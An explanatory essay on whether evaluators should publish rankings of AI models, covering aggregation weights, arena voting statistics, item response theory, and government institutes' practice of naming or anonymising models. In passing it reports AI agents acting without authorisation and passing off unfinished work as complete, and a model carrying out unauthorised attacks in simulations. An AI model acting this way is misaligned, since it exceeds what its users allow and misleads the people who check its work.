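# Ethical limits on publishing rankings of AI models

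## How AI models come to be ranked

A ranking of AI models, also called a leaderboard or league table, is a published list of named models, or of the organisations that develop them, ordered from best to worst. Most of the models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text and increasingly carry out work on a computer. There are hundreds of models, and nobody can tell how good one is just by looking at it, so evaluators (whoever tests models and publishes the results) set them tasks, count the successes, and often rank them. Most rankings concern ability, but some concern conduct. In October 2026 the ranking website Arena launched an Alignment Index, which, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, compares AI agents on failures such as acting without authorisation or passing off unfinished work as complete.

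### From scores to an order

Evaluators usually rank AI models with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that they can apply to many models. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) divides a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key, and the procedure for combining the marks into one number. The design is the quality that the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that the scores track it. A benchmark can have good content but bad design. For example, five hundred flawless chess problems measure chess, and if an evaluator labels them a test of general intelligence, checking the answer key won't reveal the mistake.

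A score is the number that comes out, most often the percentage of tasks that a model got right. Suppose an evaluator runs three invented models through three benchmarks:

| Model | Coding | Science | Refusing dangerous requests | Average | Rank | At least 60 on every test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 90 | 60 | 70 | 73.3 | 3 | Pass |
| Birch | 70 | 80 | 75 | 75.0 | 1 | Pass |
| Cedar | 62 | 78 | 82 | 74.0 | 2 | Pass |

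The evaluator could publish only the three columns of test scores, which make up a profile. A reader who needs a coding assistant can see from the profile that Ash is the one to try. The evaluator could instead publish the last column, which is a grade. A grade measures each model against a fixed standard, so all the models can pass or all can fail. All three pass here, but only Birch would pass if the pass mark were 70, and none would if it were 85.

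To publish the ranking, the evaluator has to combine the columns into one score, a step called aggregation, which requires choosing weights. With equal weights, Birch ranks first. If coding counts double, Ash ranks first with 77.5, and if refusing dangerous requests counts double, Cedar ranks first with 76, even though the models' answers haven't changed. The ranking also doesn't show how far apart the models are, so the order looks the same whether they are separated by one point or fifty.

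Evaluators sometimes run a reference model beside the main model only to help interpret the main model's scores. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI wanted to know, among other things, whether the model was cheap for what it could do, so it needed another model for comparison. It excluded the US models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text by which developers bill), which left OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI found DeepSeek's model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini was included only as a reference, but a hurried reader could easily take the comparison as a judgment of both models.

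### Averages, votes and exam papers

The simplest way to rank models is to average their benchmark scores, as the table does. The company Artificial Analysis does this on a large scale with its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a version with nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth a quarter of the total. The weights within a category are less even. In knowledge work, a set of simulated office projects accounts for 15% of the index, and the other two tests account for 5% each. The company is confident that no other metric gives a more useful overall comparison, but it concedes that the index may not suit every use and covers mainly English text.

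An average doesn't show where a model is strong or weak. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model designs, shows each model's index total next to a profile across the four categories. He works out the profile himself and warns readers not to try to reconstruct the total from it.

The weights also change. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in June that it had upgraded three evaluations, removed one and reweighted the index toward agentic work, in which a model completes a task over many steps. The company also offers separate indexes by profession for readers with narrower needs, and its *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives each index its own weights, based on how often a capability comes up in that field's work. This seems sensible, and by doing it the company acknowledges that the right order depends on the reader's needs.

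Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, has no fixed set of questions. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor to the website types any request and gets two answers side by side from "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor then votes for A, for B, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they asked for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because it is hard to get many different people to apply one marking scheme, but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

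Turning votes into an order takes some statistics, because a model may have won often only by meeting weak opponents. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952. It gives each AI model a rating $R$ and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

A computer then searches for the set of ratings that makes the actual votes most probable. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 400 is a convention from Elo ratings in chess, chosen so that a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. With a 100-point lead, the exponent is −0.25, the power of ten is 0.56, and the leader wins 1/1.56 of the votes, or about 64%. With a 10-point lead, the leader wins about 51% and so loses nearly half the time. Only differences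 between ratings enter the formula, so adding 1,000 to every rating would not change any prediction, and a rating of 1500 means nothing without the other models' ratings.

The formula involves several choices. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), by the research group that then ran the site, counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. It says the site dropped the original Elo system, which gives recent games more weight, because chess players improve but most AI models stay fixed after release, so the order of the games should not matter. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* reports a study in which four ranking methods could produce different orders from the same votes. Bradley-Terry ratings also depend on the quality of the matches, because the method assumes an unbiased sample and a chain of opponents linking every model to every other. *The Leaderboard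 Illusion* (2025) lists these conditions as part of a dispute over whether Arena treats all developers alike.

Arena will not list a model until it has at least 1,000 votes, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, but even tens of thousands of votes leave a margin of error. The site, then called LMArena, therefore began to show a "rank spread" beside each rank, meaning the best and worst places a model could hold given every model's margin. In autumn 2026 the model in fourth place on Arena's text leaderboard, from Anthropic, had a rating of 1526, give or take 8, so its true rating plausibly lay between 1518 and 1534. Its best possible place was third, because two Google models had ranges entirely above its own, and its worst was eleventh, because ten other models had ranges reaching above 1518. The gaps between ratings were also small. First place stood at 1550 and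 twentieth at 1501, and by the formula a 49-point lead means winning about 57% of votes.

CAISI used a third method, item response theory, for its overall comparison. The theory comes from psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities by testing, and CAISI treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $\delta$. The chance that the model solves the task is

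$$p = \sigma(\theta - \delta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. This is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, with a task in place of an opponent. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the record of which models solved which tasks. Unlike a plain average, this method doesn't give an unfair advantage to models tested on easier tasks. It can also handle missing results. For example, CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on one hacking benchmark from a subset of the tasks.

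CAISI put the models' abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than twelve times as high. These scores still depend on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain, but another evaluator might not. To its credit, CAISI printed the individual benchmark results above the overall score. The two models scored 100% and 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but 79% and 46% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

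### Who publishes rankings and who reads them

Arena is the best-known arena, and its *FAQ* states that the company supports itself by selling evaluations to businesses, developers and the laboratories whose models it ranks. Artificial Analysis is a commercial index. Universities maintain benchmark suites such as Stanford's HELM, which publishes its prompts, outputs and scoring. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI puzzles and keeps some of them private so that developers cannot train on them. CAISI, a US government institute, compares American models with Chinese ones, which raises an obvious question of impartiality.

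Developers also publish comparisons, usually on the day they release a model. In its own report on V4 Pro, DeepSeek rated the model about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek and CAISI had chosen different sets of tests, so their findings could differ without either having made an error. When CAISI reran one of DeepSeek's benchmarks, it got the same result as the developer. CAISI's set included some tests that are not public, and CAISI had committed to the overall suite in advance so that it could not choose benchmarks by their results.

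VentureBeat, a technology news site, describes Artificial Analysis's rankings as closely watched by developers and corporate buyers, and its own article on a change to the index shows that the press follows them too. Investors also read rankings, and Truong and colleagues note that first place can bring more attention and investment. They also give the example of policymakers, who have long used the results of face recognition tests by NIST, the US standards institute, to judge how well the algorithms perform. Developers may follow rankings most closely of all. LMArena has told its voters that their preferences already affect how laboratories train models and which ones they release, though its business depends on rankings, which gives it a reason to think so.

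It is less certain how much weight readers give to a rank. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers and found that they distrusted leaderboards but still used them to roughly narrow the list of candidates. Seven of the eight chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues, and five had barely heard of leaderboards before the study. Eight people recruited through one university department and its contacts cannot represent corporate buyers, but the interviews do suggest that rankings matter most to readers who have no knowledgeable colleague to ask.

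### The ethical question

A ranking of AI models is a public judgement on the companies and researchers behind them, whose reputations and incomes depend on it. It can mislead readers, for instance by presenting a 51% win rate as a victory, and it can be unfair to the developers.

The second kind of harm can occur without an error. On October 12, 2026, Arena changed how it scores AI agents' handling of failed commands. The old rule gave no credit to a model that never failed, so the new one is probably better, and Arena explained it openly. It also reported that many models shifted as a result. A developer whose model slipped that day lost standing because an evaluator had reconsidered what to count.

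People disagree about when an evaluator may publish a ranking. Those in favour of publishing rankings argue that people who must choose between models deserve a comparison they can use, and that without one they will have only the developers' advertising. Others would publish the measurements as profiles or grades but leave out the ranking, because it adds a claim that the tests seldom support. A harsher view is that ranking is unjust to developers even when the arithmetic is right, since it ties their public standing to tests and weights that someone else chose. A fourth view permits rankings only under rules such as equal test conditions, visible margins of error and a right of reply, which lets developers see the results, correct errors and comment before publication.

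## The case for publishing rankings

People who want evaluators to publish rankings have five main arguments. A reader can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

### Developers choose their own tests

The most common argument is that without outside comparisons, readers would have to rely mostly on developers' own announcements. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations sent a joint letter to the US Senate asking for independent evaluations. They wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what advanced models can do or whether developers keep their own safety commitments.

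Developers' announcements of new models are hard to compare. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected every benchmark that 11 prominent developers highlighted when they announced models in 2025. They counted 231 benchmarks across 139 releases. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most popular in 24.5%. The chance that two announcements picked at random both reported AIME 2025 is about 22%.

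Developers also describe the same test inconsistently. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have called it a test of reasoning, and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". Of the 231 benchmarks, 36 came wholly or partly from a developer that then used them on its own model, and none tested safety or social bias.

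Developers can mislead readers without lying. In the invented example above, Ash's developer could announce its score of 90 in coding, Birch's developer its 80 in science, and Cedar's developer its 82 in refusing dangerous requests. All three scores would be true, but a reader would learn almost nothing from them about which model to use.

When an outside group runs a leaderboard, developers don't choose the tests. The Open LLM Leaderboard, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tested every model with the same public code. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the leaderboard also made the results of every submitted model public and permanent, to discourage people from reporting only their good scores. It stopped taking submissions in March 2025.

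This is a good argument for common tests but a weaker one for rankings, because an evaluator could run every model through the same tests and publish the scores in alphabetical order. Baack and colleagues do not call for rankings. They also left out model cards, the more technical documents where developers usually put their safety results, so developers disclose more than the announcements suggest. The argument also rests on the assumption that outside evaluators treat developers evenly. If they don't, a ranking only replaces the developer's selection with the evaluator's.

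### Somebody has to choose

A hospital that can afford only one AI system has to choose one model, which means weighing the models' strengths against each other, even if nobody writes the weights down. Few buyers can test dozens of models themselves, so defenders of ranking argue that if evaluators don't publish rankings, buyers and officials will form their own from marketing. An evaluator who has spent months with the tests can probably choose better weights than a procurement officer who has only an afternoon. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) similarly says that leaderboards are popular among researchers because they give a quick overview of the top models and a common basis for comparing them.

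Raw scores can also be hard to interpret, even for experts. One of the computer scientists whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed said of MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice benchmark, "I do not understand what it means if MMLU is 68% or 72%". A minister probably wouldn't understand the difference either. All eight interviewees preferred arenas to fixed benchmarks, partly because they found votes on real requests easier to understand. They also used rankings with some care. All eight agreed that no model is best for everyone, and several waited weeks or months before trying a new top-ranked model.

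The argument's weak point is its claim about what buyers do without a ranking. Those researchers mostly asked colleagues rather than relying on advertising, and a large company might run its own trial. The argument is strongest for buyers who have neither option, so its strength depends partly on how many of them there are.

It also matters whether the evaluator's order is close to the one the buyer would have chosen with enough time. Someone who needs a coding assistant and follows the equal-weights ranking in the example will pick Birch, though Ash is much better at coding.

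### Competition on a shared test

Researchers have their own reason to want public rankings. Competing on a shared test seems to have worked very well. The statistician David Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), credits much of the success of machine learning to what the linguist Mark Liberman calls the common task framework. An organiser publishes training data, and competitors use it to build programs that make predictions. A referee then runs each program on test data the competitors have never seen and reports the score automatically.

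Donoho, following Liberman, traces the idea to research on machine translation. In the 1960s the US government asked John Pierce, of Bell Labs, to assess the field. Pierce judged it prone to "glamor and deceit", because researchers were in awe of theories of language that had not produced good translations, and his verdict all but ended American research in the field for decades. In the late 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, took up translation again. This time teams competed on a common task, while NIST withheld the test data and did the scoring. Sceptical officials could now tell from the score whether a program worked, without having to judge the theory behind it.

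In Liberman's experience, error rates in such contests fall by a fixed percentage each year until they level off, mostly through small improvements. At 10% a year, for example, an error rate of 20% would drop below 10% in seven years, though no single year would look like a breakthrough. A researcher needs a precise public score to know whether a tiny improvement is worth keeping.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, "Competitive leaderboard climbing has been the main way machine learning advances." His chief example is ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a photograph, which supported steady improvement for nearly a decade under fierce competition. Hardt calls rankings "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks, because the order of models tends to hold from one dataset to another while the scores do not. If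 Hardt is right, an evaluator who publishes the scores without the order is publishing the less reliable result.

Hardt is enthusiastic about benchmarks but accepts the main criticisms of them. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and admits that researchers noticed their success in hindsight, without a theory that predicted it. It is hard to show that competition caused the progress, since computers got faster and datasets grew over the same years. Donoho observes that machine learning has succeeded mostly in fields that used the common task framework, but organisers may have picked tasks where progress was already within reach. Winning a contest also doesn't guarantee a useful product. Donoho writes that a winning entry is essentially ready for use, then concedes in a footnote that Netflix never implemented the program that won its $1 million contest for predicting what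 its customers would watch.

The older contests also usually had one task and one score, so nobody had to choose weights, as they must for today's overall rankings. Hardt warns that modern models have trained on unknown amounts of the internet, so a worse model may have had more practice for the test. He also warns that a ranking which combines many tasks is less stable than the ImageNet ranking was. The history therefore supports a single-task leaderboard much better than a general index. A single-task ranking is also less open to dispute, because anyone can sort one column of scores.

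This argument also rests on a moral premise, that faster progress is good. The Future of Life Institute, which also signed the letter to the Senate, called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models. People who share that view could object to ability leaderboards for speeding up progress and still welcome the same competition over safety.

### Naming the laggards

Suppose an evaluator reports that three of ten leading models helped a user plan a cyberattack, but doesn't name them. Each of the ten developers can suggest that its model was among the other seven. Customers don't know which models to avoid, and journalists don't know which developers to question. If the evaluator publishes the names, the three developers face pressure to explain the results.

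Baack and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of benchmarks, describe them as a source of social pressure on developers to align with the measures. Defenders of ranking argue that this pressure is valuable because developers often have no legal duty to improve. *Saving Face* (2020), a study of face-analysis software, offers some support. Companies that auditors had already named in public had smaller gaps in accuracy between groups of people, though perhaps only on the task that the auditors had tested.

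However, an evaluator can name companies without ranking them, and a list of passes and fails would embarrass the three developers just as well. A ranking adds pressure that continues after everyone has passed, because some model is always last. Defenders see this as an advantage, since a developer that has cleared a fixed pass mark has little reason to go further. It is an advantage if developers respond by making their models safer, but they might only train them to do well on the test, which is often cheaper.

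### Results that taxpayers paid for

Government evaluations are a separate issue because the public has already paid for them. CAISI receives $10 million a year and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The government later declined to give key documents about its voluntary testing framework to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

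Officials run the tests with public money and on the public's behalf, so they need a specific reason to keep the results secret. Researchers also benefit from disclosure, as a June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) points out. ABC News compares this to the work of the US road safety agency, which drives cars into walls with dummies inside and publishes the data.

This seems right as a default, but it doesn't apply to Arena or Artificial Analysis, which are private companies. It also concerns results rather than rankings. The car comparison is closer to an argument for grades, since every car on the market could earn the road safety agency's top rating of five stars.

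The argument also assumes that publication does little damage. Detailed results could show attackers which models are easiest to misuse. Developers cooperate with the centre voluntarily, and some might stop if they expected to rank near the bottom of a government league table.

### Whether a flawed ranking is better than none

Critics can answer most of these arguments by saying that the tests aren't good enough. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim agrees that the tests have serious problems. A score can change with the model version, the wording of the request and the software around the model, and the same model may answer differently when an evaluator repeats the test. But he argues that policymakers will make decisions anyway, often with no evidence at all if they ignore evaluations. "Even bad evaluations give some information", he writes, and the first piece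 of information is usually the most valuable.

That is a convincing case for measuring models, but less clearly a case for ranking them. Manheim makes points that support both sides. He says comparing models makes the problems "far worse", partly because newer models may have trained on the questions and answers that evaluators used for older ones. But he also says a score of 90% often has no clear meaning by itself, whereas a comparison gives at least a noisy indication of which model is more capable.

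He adds that bad evaluations help especially when readers understand what the evaluator tested. A buyer might be choosing between two models, one of which suits her work better, with a ranking that puts the better one first 60% of the time. If she knows nothing else, the ranking raises her chance of choosing well from 50% to 60%. But if she has a colleague who is right 70% of the time and ignores him because the ranking looks more scientific, her chance falls from 70% to 60%.

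If she understands how weak the ranking is, she will keep following her colleague, because when his choice differs from the ranking's, he is still right about 61% of the time if their errors are unrelated. The ranking doesn't change her choice, so her chance of being right stays at 70%. Manheim himself notes that information that changes nobody's actions is, in a formal sense, worthless.

A flawed ranking can be better than none for one reader and worse for another, depending on how often the order is right for the reader's task, what other advice the reader has, and how much the reader trusts the ranking. A table of scores can also mislead people, but it lets readers find the column that matters to them.

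## The case for measuring without ranking

Some evaluators agree that outsiders should test AI models and publish the results, but they won't rank the models. They treat a score and a ranking as different claims. To report that a model solved 18 of 40 hacking tasks, an evaluator only has to run those tasks properly. To report that it is better at hacking than a rival, the evaluator also has to give both models an equal chance, which is much harder. Government institutes, especially the UK's, have been the clearest supporters of this view, although the UK institute partly moved away from it in 2026.

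### Colours instead of names

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the institute said it was not a regulator and did not aim to designate any system "safe". It said it would publish only some of its results and would limit the release of proprietary and sensitive information.

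The first test results came out that May, in UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024). They covered five models that the public could already use, which the institute called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that nobody could tell which models these were, or whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

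The institute replaced the models' names with colours but still compared their results. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of short software tasks, and Green completed less than 10%. Most models rarely complied with openly harmful requests, but Green complied with up to 28% of one set. Readers could have ranked the colours on several tests without knowing which chatbot to avoid. The institute gave each developer the detailed findings for its own model.

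By December 2025, UK AISI had studied more than 30 models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it mostly combined their results, explaining that it wanted to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". Several of the charts use a best-so-far line, which plots the highest score any model has reached by each date. If models released in January, March and June score 30%, 25% and 50%, the line stays at 30% until June and then rises to 50%. The March model doesn't affect the line, so the chart doesn't show that its developer scored lowest.

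A score published without rival models' scores needs another point of comparison, and UK AISI often uses human performance. Experts with PhDs scored 38% on its biology questions, and by 2025 the best models were beating them by up to 60%. The institute also measures hacking ability by how long tasks take human experts. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A minister who can't interpret a score of 68% on a multiple-choice benchmark could probably understand that. The human times are uncertain too, since the institute timed experts on only some of the tasks and estimated the rest.

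### Why the o1 test was not a contest

In December 2024, after testing OpenAI's o1 before its release, the UK institute and its American counterpart (US AISI, since renamed CAISI) gave their fullest reasons for not ranking models. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) named four other models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, but used them only as references for judging what o1 could add to the risks when similar models were already available. They warned that their figures "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities" and did not endorse any system. A month earlier, they had said in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that their comparisons were meant only to show how far the new model had improved.

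It would have been hard to name a winner anyway. US AISI gave each model ten attempts at each of 40 public hacking challenges. o1 solved 45% of them and the best reference model 35%. That 10-point lead amounts to four challenges, and by the institutes' own formula, the standard error of o1's score (roughly, how much it would typically vary with a different selection of tasks) is about eight points. On the easiest of UK AISI's own challenges, o1 did worse than the best reference model, solving 79% to its 90%, and at the next difficulty level both solved 46%.

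One of the institutes' two reasons for caution is that a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps, may suit some models better than others for reasons unrelated to their ability. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so the institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. Without those changes o1 would presumably have scored lower, and with more work on the scaffold it might have scored higher. The published margins of error don't include this uncertainty, which can be large. On one software benchmark in late 2024, UK AISI found that the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a basic scaffold.

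An imperfect scaffold undermines a ranking much more than it undermines a single measurement. Suppose one model scores 60% and another 50%, and neither has seen the answers in training. The evaluator can say that the first model can do at least 60% of the tasks and the second at least 50%. But with a better scaffold the second might reach 70% while the first stays at 60%, so the scores don't settle which is more capable. An institute looking for dangerous abilities can still use these minimum figures. A model that can carry out an attack with a poor scaffold is a cause for concern whatever other models can do, though a low score can't show that a model is safe.

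The institutes' other reason is running cost. A user can often get better results by letting a model try more times, so a fair comparison for a buyer would give each model the same budget, but the institutes mostly gave each model the same number of attempts and messages. On the American challenges, o1 solved an average of 35% on a single attempt. The best reference model solved 30% on a single attempt and 35% within ten. Suppose the same reference model was best in both cases and cost a tenth as much per attempt as o1. A buyer who could recognise a correct solution would then get 35% from either model for the same money, even though o1 is ahead when both models get the same number of attempts.

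### The comparisons of 2026

Some of UK AISI's work in 2026 still avoids comparing developers. *Updates on AISI's work* reports a September finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Readers can learn from this whether OpenAI's models are getting worse in this respect, but not whether Anthropic's or Google's are any better.

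But in other posts UK AISI does compare named rivals. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that two Chinese models that anyone can download and run, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute wanted to know how long defenders have to prepare before today's strongest hacking abilities become available without safeguards, and it could not have found out by testing a single model. This seems to me a decisive objection to a rule against all comparisons.

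By that standard, the post also addresses one of the two problems in the o1 test by reporting costs. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. The scaffold problem remains because the institute did not tune its set-up for the open models, and it says its results probably understate their performance slightly.

Later that month the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how far models got through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the leading US models, which the report doesn't name, averaged 28.5 steps. CAISI has gone further on its own and compared Chinese and American models on overall ability,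 as in its evaluation of GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026).

UK AISI had used the same simulated attack in May, when a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The institute was wise not to declare a winner. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, one would lead by at least six to three about 37% of the time.

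Making models comparable can also make the individual measurements worse. For its estimates of working time, UK AISI limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare results over time. It acknowledges that the limit understates what the strongest models can do, and that recent models gain the most from a larger allowance. An evaluator interested only in what the newest model could do would have raised the limit.

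The institutes' shared guidance also allows comparisons. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK and the US, lists comparing models' capabilities as a possible reason for an evaluation. It tells evaluators to score every model's answers the same way, but lets the prompts and settings depend on the purpose of the test. A more defensible version of the view would therefore allow evaluators to compare rival models on one ability when a particular decision requires it, and would rule out only general league tables.

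### Findings that outlast the models

A separate argument is that comparisons go out of date too quickly to be worth much. In a March 2026 blog post, *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, Ehud Reiter complains that research papers are full of tables comparing models that developers have usually replaced by the time anyone reads the papers. He asks why anyone should care whether an obsolete version of GPT is better than an obsolete version of Gemini.

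Reiter, a computer scientist, still wants researchers to test several models. He thinks the highest score is worth knowing because it shows how close a problem is to being solved. He is more interested in weaknesses that all the models share, because they may reveal a limit of the technology. He gives the example of a study in which members of the public used chatbots to diagnose a patient in a fictional scenario. They identified a relevant condition 42–54% of the time with GPT-4o and 34–40% of the time with Command R+. Reiter doesn't find that gap interesting, because it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is better than Command A, the newer models in those two families.

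He is more interested in the finding that people without a chatbot did better than either group, at 55–67%. The models did much better when the researchers gave them the scenario directly, so they had the medical knowledge but couldn't get the right information from the user. A developer could learn from that even after all the models in the study were no longer available.

Reiter's argument works well against journal articles but less well against a live leaderboard, which can add a new model within days. Someone choosing a model now needs to know how current models compare, even if the answer will soon be useless. But a live ranking can also go out of date without anyone noticing, because a model can change while keeping its name. The version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested in May did better than the one it had tested earlier under the same name.

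The international network had already put something like Reiter's advice into practice. In July 2025 its members published a joint test of AI agents, described in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, and called the models A to F. They said they were mainly interested in testing methods, because earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method could greatly affect the results. Models A and B did tasks involving fraud and sensitive information in nine languages, while C and D judged whether they had behaved safely. The judges disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages they were too lenient. An evaluator doesn't need to know which models these were to learn not to rely on AI judges alone.

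In their full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe Model A only as larger and closed, and Model B only as smaller and open. They used more than one model because this could reveal patterns a single model would not, but they also published separate results for each. In its best language, Model A behaved safely in about 57% of tasks, and Model B in about 35%.

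Some of the lessons about method also depended on the model. In the hacking tests, Model F became less accurate as the testers raised its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, while Model E hardly changed. Another evaluator about to test Model F would want to know that, but can't tell which model it is. The anonymity made the exercise less useful even for the specialists it was meant to help.

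### Who benefits from anonymity

The institutes' main stated reasons for not ranking models are that their tests can't support a fair comparison, that they want to study trends or methods, and that they don't endorse products. They may well also have wanted to avoid embarrassing OpenAI and Anthropic, because they depend on companies like these for access to unreleased models. That motive is an inference from the institutes' position, and UK AISI's willingness to publish an unflattering result about GPT-6 Astra is some evidence against it.

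Whatever the motive, anonymity prevents users from using safety findings to choose a model, though developers can still use them to improve their products. People who relied on the Green model in 2024 had no way to learn that it was unusually willing to help with harmful requests. In 2025, UK AISI reported that one model took experts 40 times as much effort to break into as another released six months earlier, but a company choosing between the two would have needed their names.

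*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), also favours transparency by default. It recommends that evaluators state which model they tested, including the version and settings, so that others can repeat the test or judge whether it applies to them. Its list of things to withhold includes dangerous test questions and methods of attack, but not the model's name.

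Two arguments for hiding models' names are reasonable in particular cases, but they don't justify hiding names as a general rule. The first is that names would sometimes add little. In May 2024 the institute got round the safeguards of every model it attacked, so a customer who switched from Green to Blue would still have had a vulnerable model. The second is that names might help attackers choose a target.

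The better reply is that an evaluator can name models without ranking them. A profile of each named model, with the test conditions and margins of error, would give users the information that the colour names hid.

Readers could still sort the scores themselves, and journalists probably would. ISED gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 on a test of 100 questions. The first model's plausible range runs from 74 to 89, so the test gives little reason to think that the second is better. If the evaluator prints only the two scores, many readers will conclude that the second model is better. To prevent that, the evaluator has to say that the test can't show which model is better, so it has to make at least that comparison itself.

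## The case that ranking is unjust

Some critics would object to a league table of AI models even if every test in it were accurate and every developer had an equal chance. They think ranking lets a few organisations decide for everyone else what counts as good work in AI. Branford and Kraft (2026) give the fullest version of this argument in *The Benchmark Trap*. They criticise the whole culture of benchmarking, and leaderboards are the part of it where the developers with the best scores gain prestige, citations and trust. A further step is therefore needed to show that the argument condemns ranking in particular.

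### One number for different things

The objection draws on what sociologists call commensuration, which means comparing different things on a common scale, as when we compare a haircut and a sack of rice by price. An overall ranking does the same with a model's qualities. In the invented example, equal weights put Birch above Cedar because Birch scored ten points more in coding and science together and only seven points fewer for refusing dangerous requests. The evaluator has in effect decided that the ten points of ability outweigh the seven points of caution, but a reader who sees only "1. Birch, 2. Cedar" can't see that decision. Some people would also deny that strength in one of these qualities can make up for weakness in another. A hospital, for example, might hold that no amount of coding skill makes up for helping a poisoner.

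Sometimes the qualities conflict directly. Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky (2024), in *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness*, give the example of programs that caption images. Some blind and low-vision users want captions to include a person's apparent gender because it helps them understand the scene, but transgender and non-binary people may object to a computer guessing it. One test could reward correct guesses and another could reward not guessing. A leaderboard that averaged the two would hide the disagreement without helping either group.

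Defenders of ranking can reply that an evaluator can publish the weights, as Artificial Analysis does, so the decision doesn't have to be hidden. This is only a partial answer, because the evaluator still chooses one trade-off for every reader.

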